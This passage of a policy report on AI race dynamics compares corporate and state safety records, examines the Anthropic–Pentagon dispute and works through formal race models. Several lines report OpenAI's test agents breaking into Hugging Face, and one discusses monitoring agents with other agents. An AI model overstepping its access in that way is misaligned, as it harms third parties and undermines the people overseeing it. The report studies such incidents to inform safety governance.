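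**Conflicts of interest.** METR took no payment for its Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR needs good relations with developers, and that the fear of discouraging future invitations affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors. Some vetting is reasonable, because an assessor could carry secrets to a rival, but a regulator or an industry fund could choose and pay the assessors.

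Mowshowitz is right to welcome the agreements and to say that they fall short of Altman's promise. He also observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The assessors can warn and publish, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop a run or a release. The assessors can also warn only about problems they learn of. If the four projects had been under way on 27 June, they would probably not have covered an on-call engineer's advice to let a cybersecurity test continue, and an engineer who doubted that advice might have needed OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Apollo.

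## What military and state projects show

Governments might run frontier AI more safely than companies do, because a government project doesn't need customers and can't go bankrupt, and because governments have long experience of running dangerous technologies. But their safety record is mixed. It includes one of the best safety programmes in engineering, as well as an accident that officials lied about for 13 years.

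| | Company | State project |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressure to finish** | Rivals can take customers, investors and staff | Leaders may fear losing a war, though the budget usually survives a delay |
| **Secrecy** | Contracts protect trade secrets, and breaking one costs money | The law protects most of the work, and breaking it can mean prison |
| **Chain of command** | Chief executive, directors and sometimes shareholders | Officers or officials, a minister and a head of government |
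| **Room for dissent** | Staff can resign, join a rival and say some things in public | Staff can object internally, but may lose their security clearance and with it their career |
| **Who pays for accidents** | Victims and state governments can sue the company | Often taxpayers or the victims, because a government can claim immunity |

Fear of an enemy can be stronger than the constant pressure of commercial competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might reason about AI as some people did in the Cold War, when "Better dead than Red" meant that defeat was worse than risking nuclear war. That attitude corresponds to an enmity (e) of 1 or higher. At e = 1, a leader would go ahead at any risk below 100% rather than let the rival win, however careful the rival is.

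### The Manhattan Project

The United States spent about $2 billion building the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. General Leslie Groves ran the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its laboratory at Los Alamos.

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would release more heat and could ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders, recalled years later an agreement to go ahead only if the chance was below about three in a million. Bethe rejected that story. The formal report, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the first test.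 They concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work highly desirable.

Christiano's 15% risk of losing control of AI within three years is 50,000 times Compton's limit. The two numbers are hard to compare because the physicists could calculate from known laws, but the lack of such laws for AI is a reason for more caution. Even good physicists can leave something out of a calculation. American designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954 to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

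Groves let people know only what their own jobs required, a policy called compartmentalisation. It made an accident more likely at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where workers enriching uranium didn't know that it can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts when dissolved in water than when dry. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, a colleague from Los Alamos noticed the danger on a visit. The army let Feynman explain it to the plant's staff after he said that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for their safety. Despite this secrecy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. An AI project should guard its weights and training methods closely, but tell everyone who handles a model what it has done in tests.

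Two scientists at Los Alamos died after accidents while testing how close a ball of plutonium was to a chain reaction. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night against the rules, dropped a heavy metal brick onto the core, and he died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold two metal half-shells apart around the same core when it slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory replaced hand work with remote-controlled machines only after this second accident. Familiarity probably explains the accidents, or at least Slotin's, since he had done the experiment many times. Wartime urgency can't explain them, because Japan had announced its surrender before either one.

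Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was far from building one, but the project didn't slow down. Japan was still fighting, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had to justify the money he had spent. According to the physicist Joseph Rotblat, Groves had said at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

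Rotblat left at the end of 1944 and is the only scientist known to have quit the project for reasons of conscience. He wrote in 1985 that security officers had suspected him of planning to spy, and that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Coxon, by contrast, could explain his resignation from Anthropic to reporters. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition to restrict the bomb's use, but President Truman never saw it. If a government started an AI project in response to a rival that turned out to be weak, the project's staff might not learn this, and those who did could find it hard to object.

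The first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, spread fallout over New Mexico. The army evacuated nobody beforehand and told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. In 1990 Congress agreed to compensate people who had lived downwind of later tests in Nevada, but it didn't include those in New Mexico until July 2025.

### The missile gap

In August 1958 American intelligence officers estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961 satellite photographs had led the officers to reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the true number of about four.

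American intelligence analysts had based their estimates of Soviet missile numbers on how many missiles Soviet factories could build rather than how many they were building. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles to conceal how few he had. The US Air Force, which would operate any new American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 McNamara acknowledged that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The mistaken belief in a gap had helped to start an arms race, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

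Rendall and colleagues think Americans could be making the same mistake about China. They don't see the secrecy or strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They add that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in exaggerating the threat. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans insist that it already is.

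The qualification "in public" matters because a secret project would look much the same from outside. Satellites settled the argument about missiles, but AI is harder to count because a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what runs inside it. American officials should therefore treat claims of a Chinese race as unproven, and pay for better intelligence before they accept a large risk based on them.

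### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the Berkeley group's optimism about high-reliability organisations by studying the safety of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he reasoned that this case should favour their view, because leaders cared intensely about preventing an accidental war, crews trained constantly, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. If Perrow's theory of normal accidents explained events even there, that would be strong evidence for it. Sagan searched military records for near misses and found far more than he had expected.

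On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air force site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead, and pilots started taxiing nuclear-armed fighters towards the runway. An officer drove out with his lights flashing and stopped them.

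The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that commanders could tell a broken radio link from a Soviet attack. On 21 January 1968, the bomber caught fire and crashed about 12 kilometres from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None caused a nuclear explosion. But if one had, or if the aircraft had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber watching it, which is what they expected to see in an attack. Developers that use AI agents to monitor other agents should look for the same weakness, because a single fault could affect both.

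Sagan also found that units had reasons to hide their mistakes, so their superiors learned less from near misses than the Berkeley view would predict. La Porte replied for the Berkeley group that Sagan had treated its descriptions of a few unusual organisations as a theory it had never proposed. This complaint is fair, and near misses can support either side, since somebody did stop the aircraft at Volk Field. But the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't show which side is right. Even with a 3.6% yearly chance of such an explosion, the United States would have had a 5% chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one.

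### Naval Reactors

The US Navy provides the best evidence that a military organisation can run a dangerous technology safely. Admiral Hyman Rickover led its reactor programme, Naval Reactors, from 1949 to 1982. The programme's first submarine, the Nautilus, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. By the mid-2010s the Navy had run its reactors for more than 6,200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident. Two of its nuclear submarines sank, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, with a total of 228 people on board, but investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss.

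Luck could account for part of this record. By 2011 civilian power stations had had five serious core meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years, or one every 2,900 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had a 12% chance of completing its 6,200 reactor-years without a meltdown. Naval reactors are also smaller than civilian ones.

The Soviet navy is a more useful comparison, since it had a similar mission and was similarly secretive. Reactor accidents on the submarines K-19 in 1961, K-27 in 1968 and K-431 in 1985 killed at least 27 people. The Soviet Union had rushed to build K-19 to catch up with the Americans, and its reactor had no backup cooling system. In January 1961, the US Army's experimental SL-1 reactor in Idaho exploded and killed three operators. The contrast with Naval Reactors' safety record suggests that its practices helped prevent such accidents.

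Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, also held a post in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so an admiral who wanted a ship sooner couldn't simply overrule him. His office, Naval Reactors, was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. He chose conservative designs, interviewed officers himself before accepting them, and had crews train on working reactors on land. Captains wrote to him directly about problems. The investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident recommended that NASA learn from Naval Reactors, and praised Naval Reactors managers for asking for minority opinions when nobody had offered one.

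Rickover was an autocrat, and in 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from a contractor. His successors have maintained the safety record for more than 40 years, which partly answers the worry about relying on a founder. An executive order in 1982, which Congress later made permanent, gave each director an eight-year term. The culture has still had failures. In 2007, for example, the Navy found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped chemical checks on the reactor's water and falsified the records.

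AI developers could copy the long fixed term, the direct reports and the request for minority opinions. The conservative designs would be harder to copy, because Rickover improved one kind of reactor over decades and no frontier developer keeps a model for that long. A state project could go more slowly, but only if the government let it.

### Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had heard from colleagues how it happened. Workers had reportedly removed a clogged filter and nobody recorded this in the official log, so the next shift started the machines without the filter.

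Officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have exposed an illegal programme. Doctors treated patients without knowing what the patients had breathed in. Many victims fell ill more than a week after the release, and prompt antibiotics might have saved some of them. The KGB took the hospital records, but two pathologists hid tissue samples and notes.

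In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, then showed that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Outsiders had wrongly believed that a dangerous programme did not exist, which was the opposite of the mistake made over the missile gap.

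OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim did, and California sued the company within four months. A secret state project could hide such an attack for years, and California's attorney general would probably have no power over a federal project. If a government builds frontier AI, inspectors who answer to the legislature should have the right to examine its accidents.

### A government AI project

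In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that year that the United States should build a lead so that it could use part of it to make AI safe and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A government might also protect model weights better than a company, and could slow down without losing customers.

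Rendall and colleagues argue that Aschenbrenner's plan might lead China to start a war to prevent the United States from getting far ahead, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. They also object that the plan works only if the government cares about safety, and say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. Finally, they argue that racing would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

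Aschenbrenner is right that a leader with time to spare can be more cautious, but leads are easy to overestimate. In 1945 Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to build a bomb. It needed four, partly because of Fuchs's spying. A country that planned to spend six months of a one-year AI lead on safety would lose that option if a spy copied the weights in the third month. The objection about the government's priorities is stronger still, because a lead doesn't improve safety if the president would rather extend it than use it for safety work.

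Neither the United States nor China is known to have a government project to build AGI. In the United States, companies build the models, and the government buys them and tests some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions voluntary testing by the National Security Agency under an executive order of 2 June. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, uses AI for scientific research. Trump's order compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its stated aim is not AGI. The government has also allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do in an all-out race.

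China's leading developers are mostly companies too, but its government can press them more directly. Since August 2023 it has required security assessments for public AI services that could influence opinion, although systems not offered to the public are exempt. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a Chinese developer would have little legal basis for refusing the security services. An American developer can refuse, although doing so can harm the company, as Anthropic found in 2026.

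### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

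On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop those limits as well. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

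The department argues that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On that account, the department objected more to a supplier's veto than to the limits themselves.

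It also feared that people might die if Claude refused a task during an operation. This fear grew out of a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, based on press reports in the court record. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

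Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to fight without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI can learn about Americans from their data. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic could not technically enforce the two limits or directly see how the department used the model, so it relied on the department to keep its word.

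The courts have split because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Hegseth had just proposed treating the company as essential to national security and the department kept negotiating with it after the ban. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

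The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The law in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

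The evidence that Claude was unreliable was weak. The government cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but these came from the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). However, judges often defer to the military on such questions. The appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion in April after weighing limited financial harm to one company against judges managing military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

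On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By then the dispute may have been largely settled in practice, because officials had planned to move all classified AI work away from Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

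The department was entitled to choose another supplier, as Lin accepted. Barring its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went much further, and other developers will have noticed the consequences of refusing. The appeals court's reasoning could also affect them directly, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and a department that disliked those refusals could try to exclude the developer.

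OpenAI says its own contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the terms are as firm as that summary suggests, the department has accepted from OpenAI much of what it punished Anthropic for demanding. OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Congress would be a better source of these limits than any company's contract, because a law would bind the department whichever supplier it chose, and voters could replace the legislators who wrote it. Legislation would also meet both Blanche's objection and Amodei's concern that the existing rules are out of date.

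## The basic model of an AI race

The Department of Defense could punish Anthropic partly because other developers were willing to take its place. Competition puts a similar pressure on safety effort, even between two equally able developers who can only be careful or cut corners. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race between any number of developers who differ in ability and can each choose any level of precaution. *AI & Society* published the model in 2016, and economists who study AI races still compare their own models with it.

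The model has n developers. Each has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ and doesn't depend on anyone else's. Each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A developer's score is c − s, and the one with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers build nothing, so their safety levels don't enter this probability. As before, a developer gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival does and 0 in a disaster.

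The number μ measures how much ability counts relative to recklessness. A developer that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If μ = 1, this lets the least capable possible developer match the most capable one, provided the most capable one takes every precaution. If μ = 5, it closes only a fifth of the gap between them.

### Nobody knows how capable anyone is

If developers don't know even their own capability, they all face the same problem and choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A developer that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to it, because the winner succeeds with probability s and the developer prefers its own success to a rival's by e. It therefore gains εse/μ. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. In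 equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is below en. Above that, everyone chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) below the threshold and zero above it.

With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Neither gains from this risk, since each wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe. With five developers, the risk of disaster is 80%. Each expects to win only one race in five, so its own carelessness seldom harms it.

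Armstrong and colleagues thought this case resembled AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The case describes 2026 poorly, since developers can now test one another's products.

### Each knows only its own capability

A developer that knows its own capability, x, can adjust its safety to it. More capable developers still get higher scores, so the most capable one wins. A developer with capability x therefore wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that the other n − 1 developers are all less capable.

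The developer again weighs a small cut in safety against the added danger, but a slightly more capable rival also chooses slightly more safety, so that rival's score is closer than its capability would suggest. If safety rises with capability at a rate s′, a cut of ε is enough to overtake rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling what they have in common leaves se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′). The solution is

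s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

with a maximum of 1. Writing K for en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

Weak developers take the biggest risks because they rarely win, so their recklessness rarely harms them. More surprisingly, strong developers don't make up for this. K is never smaller than en, so whenever μ is below en, even the most capable developer is no safer than it would have been in complete ignorance. Strong developers are more careful than weak ones, which brings their scores closer together and lets a developer overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety. With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 1, the best possible developer chooses a safety level of 0.5 and everyone else chooses less, so the risk rises from 50% under complete ignorance to 67%.

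### Everyone knows everyone's capability

Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the runner-up can win only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s − Δ is no larger than s(1 − e), so the most safety the leader can afford is

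s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if Δ is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, for example, the leader chooses 0.4. The runner-up could win with a safety just under 0.2, but it does as well by losing, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Averaging over all possible leads gives a chance of disaster of

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e, and 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

With n developers, the average lead is μ/(n + 1). At e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. If μ is also 1, the average lead with two developers is 1/3, so the risk is 67%. With five developers, the average lead falls to 1/6 and the risk rises to 83%.

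### Information, enmity and the number of developers

The table gives the chance of disaster for several combinations.

| Developers (n) | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
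| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

**Information.** The risk is never higher when developers know nobody's capabilities, including their own, than when they know some. Whether it is higher when they know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on μ and e. If capabilities are private, a reckless winner must be weak, and a weak developer wins only if all the others are weak too. If capabilities are public, the leader is reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind, which requires only two developers with similar capabilities. As capability becomes more important, the risk therefore falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ in the private case but only 1/μ in the public one. For two developers with e = 0.5, doubling μ from 5 to 10 cuts the private risk from 3.0% to 0.75%, but the public risk only from 9.7% to 4.9%.

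When ability matters little and enmity is moderate, public information is safer than private information. At μ = 1 and e = 0.5, every developer takes some risk with private information, however capable it is, while with public information a leader can be completely safe once its lead reaches 0.5. With two developers at this level of enmity, public information becomes more dangerous when μ is above about 1.67.

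These findings concern information about capability, so they give a reason to be careful about publishing how close the second-placed developer is to the leader. The model doesn't suggest that developers would be less safe if they told each other about accidents or safety test results, so it isn't an argument against embedded assessors or incident disclosure rules.

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. With two developers and μ = 1, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk when developers have no information, and lowers it from 67% to 56% with private information and to 42% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

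In the basic model, all developers feel equal enmity towards one another, which is plainly untrue of real developers. Musk's view of Hassabis in 2016, for example, was much darker than most people's. The assumption is easy to drop in the public case, because the runner-up's enmity affects how safe the leader can be, but the leader's own does not. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can be completely safe if the runner-up's enmity, e, is 0.2, but must accept an 80% risk of disaster if it is 1. A leading developer that wants to be careful should therefore worry more about its rivals' enmity than about its own.

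Adding developers increases the risk if none of them knows any developer's capability, including its own. It also does so if they all know each other's capabilities, because the leader's advantage tends to be smaller. If each developer knows only its own capability, adding developers increases the risk only when μ is low. At e = 0.5, for example, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% when μ = 5.

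The exception arises because only developers with a capability below K take any risk. With two developers K is 1.5, and the chance that both fall below it is 0.3², or 9%. In those cases the winner causes a disaster a third of the time, so the overall risk is 3.0%. With five developers K rises to 3, so more of them are willing to take risks, but the chance that all five fall below it is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The winner is then usually close to K and causes a disaster only a sixth of the time. Armstrong and colleagues don't treat this as a reason to break up developers, except in very specific situations, because the new ones would have to remain ignorant of each other's capabilities. With public information and the same values, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 9.7% to 22%.

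### Adding luck

In the original model the highest score always wins, although research often depends on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two states and lets the one with the lower score sometimes win. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 73% if m = 5 and 88% if m = 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

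Luck usually makes the race safer, because there is less point in giving up safety for an advantage that may not matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is high, meaning that luck plays a small role. In their main example, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the switch comes at about m = 6. Public information is dangerous because close rivals compete for small advantages, and luck quickly reduces the value of a small advantage. With private information, the typical gap between winner and loser is larger, so a little luck changes the states' choices less.

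The size of the effect depends heavily on μ. If luck plays no part, the original formulas give a risk of 49.5% for both kinds of information at μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. At μ = 5 they give about 5% for private information and 17% for public. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise being open about capabilities early in a technology's development and more guarded near the end. Following this advice therefore makes a large difference only if ability matters much more than corner-cutting.

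They think decisiveness rose during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could predict fairly well how long the work would take, and they spent far more on it. For AI, m is probably high if more computing power reliably produces a better model, and low if the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Developers disagree about this.

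Emery-Xu and colleagues also sort four historical cases by how much rivals knew and how far apart they were. The missile gap is their example of a state that took risks because it wrongly believed it was behind. When the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States was close behind and hurried to catch up, launching its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Most countries know that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and have accepted a treaty that gives them civilian nuclear technology instead of weapons. These cases fit the model, but they are thin evidence because there is only one for each combination, and they mostly show how fast states built things rather than how much safety they gave up.

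The same model also lets the loser cause disasters, which suits AI much better than the original assumption that only the winner can. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when nobody had won the race. If the loser's carelessness counts as much as the winner's, each state has less reason to be careful, because some of the benefit of its precautions goes to a rival. With no information or luck, e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Losers may be more careful when enmity is lower. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

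### Whether more firms make the race riskier

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replaced the abstract trade-off between capability and safety with a budget. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. The exception that Armstrong and colleagues found for private information does not hold in this model.

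In the 2026 model, firms can also be better off if nobody builds AGI. The 2013 model can't represent this, because somebody always builds the AI and the worst possible payoff is zero. Suppose success is worth 100 to the first firm, a disaster costs every firm 100, and the chance of disaster is 20%. With two equal firms, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 20. The expected payoff falls to zero with four firms, and to 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 − 20 = −4 with five. All five would then prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that dropped out by itself would do even worse, since it would give up its chance at the prize and still face a 20% chance of losing 100.

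Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical number of firms in their full model. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news service, that when there are more firms than this, each keeps racing because a catastrophe would affect it whether or not it took part. This may be why some AI leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology. A rule that slowed every firm down could leave each of them better off, so their leaders could sincerely want one out of self-interest.

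The critical number also affects how more computing power or money changes the risk. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also lower the risk, because firms spend part of the increase on safety. Above the critical number, the effect on risk reverses. A government that limited every developer's computing power could therefore make a race between two or three firms more dangerous, although AGI would arrive later.

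A year earlier, Polborn, one of the three, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), every player ends up with a working product, and the most reckless player determines the chance of catastrophe. The risk is highest with two competitors. A player that causes a catastrophe suffers it in full however many rivals it has, but with more rivals, slightly relaxing its own safety is less likely to win it the contest. In one example, where the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, the risk is 6.7% with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten.

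These figures depend on two favourable assumptions. The first is that the players settle on the safest equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible, because a single cautious player would only lose ground. The second is that newcomers are no more eager to win than existing players. In the same example, a third player with the same preferences lowers the risk to 6.1%, but one who values winning twice as much raises it to 11%, because the most eager player sets the level of safety for all, as Polborn shows. A new AI developer is often somebody who thought the existing ones were too slow, too cautious or too untrustworthy, so the more pessimistic result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is a better guide to the present industry, though it doesn't settle whether existing developers should merge.

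### Free precautions and repeated choices

All these models assume that safety precautions slow a developer down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that systems need some kinds of safety to work in the real world. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September 2026 supports the objection, since better containment might have prevented the delay. But a developer has its own reasons to take precautions that save at least as much time as they take, whoever its rivals are. The race models apply to precautions that slow it down overall, such as delaying a release or using computing power to monitor an AI system that seems to behave well.

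The 2013 model also assumes that an AI built with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. Under that assumption, the risk with two developers, no information, e = 1 and μ = 1 was 50%. If complete carelessness leads to disaster only 80% of the time, each cut in safety adds less danger, so developers make more cuts and the equilibrium risk rises to 60%. If carelessness leads to disaster 20% of the time, both developers drop every precaution and the risk is 20%. Competitors' responses can thus partly or even wholly offset the benefit of making a technology inherently safer, unless the improvement is large.

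A more serious limitation of the model is that developers all choose their level of safety at the same moment and can't change it afterwards. Real developers watch each other and respond. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may rush to deploy AI to be first, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. Being able to respond also changes the effect of information. A developer that can see how close its rival is may cut corners, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but one that can see its rival stop may be willing to stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that this second response can't arise in a model where everyone chooses only once.

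## Races that unfold over time

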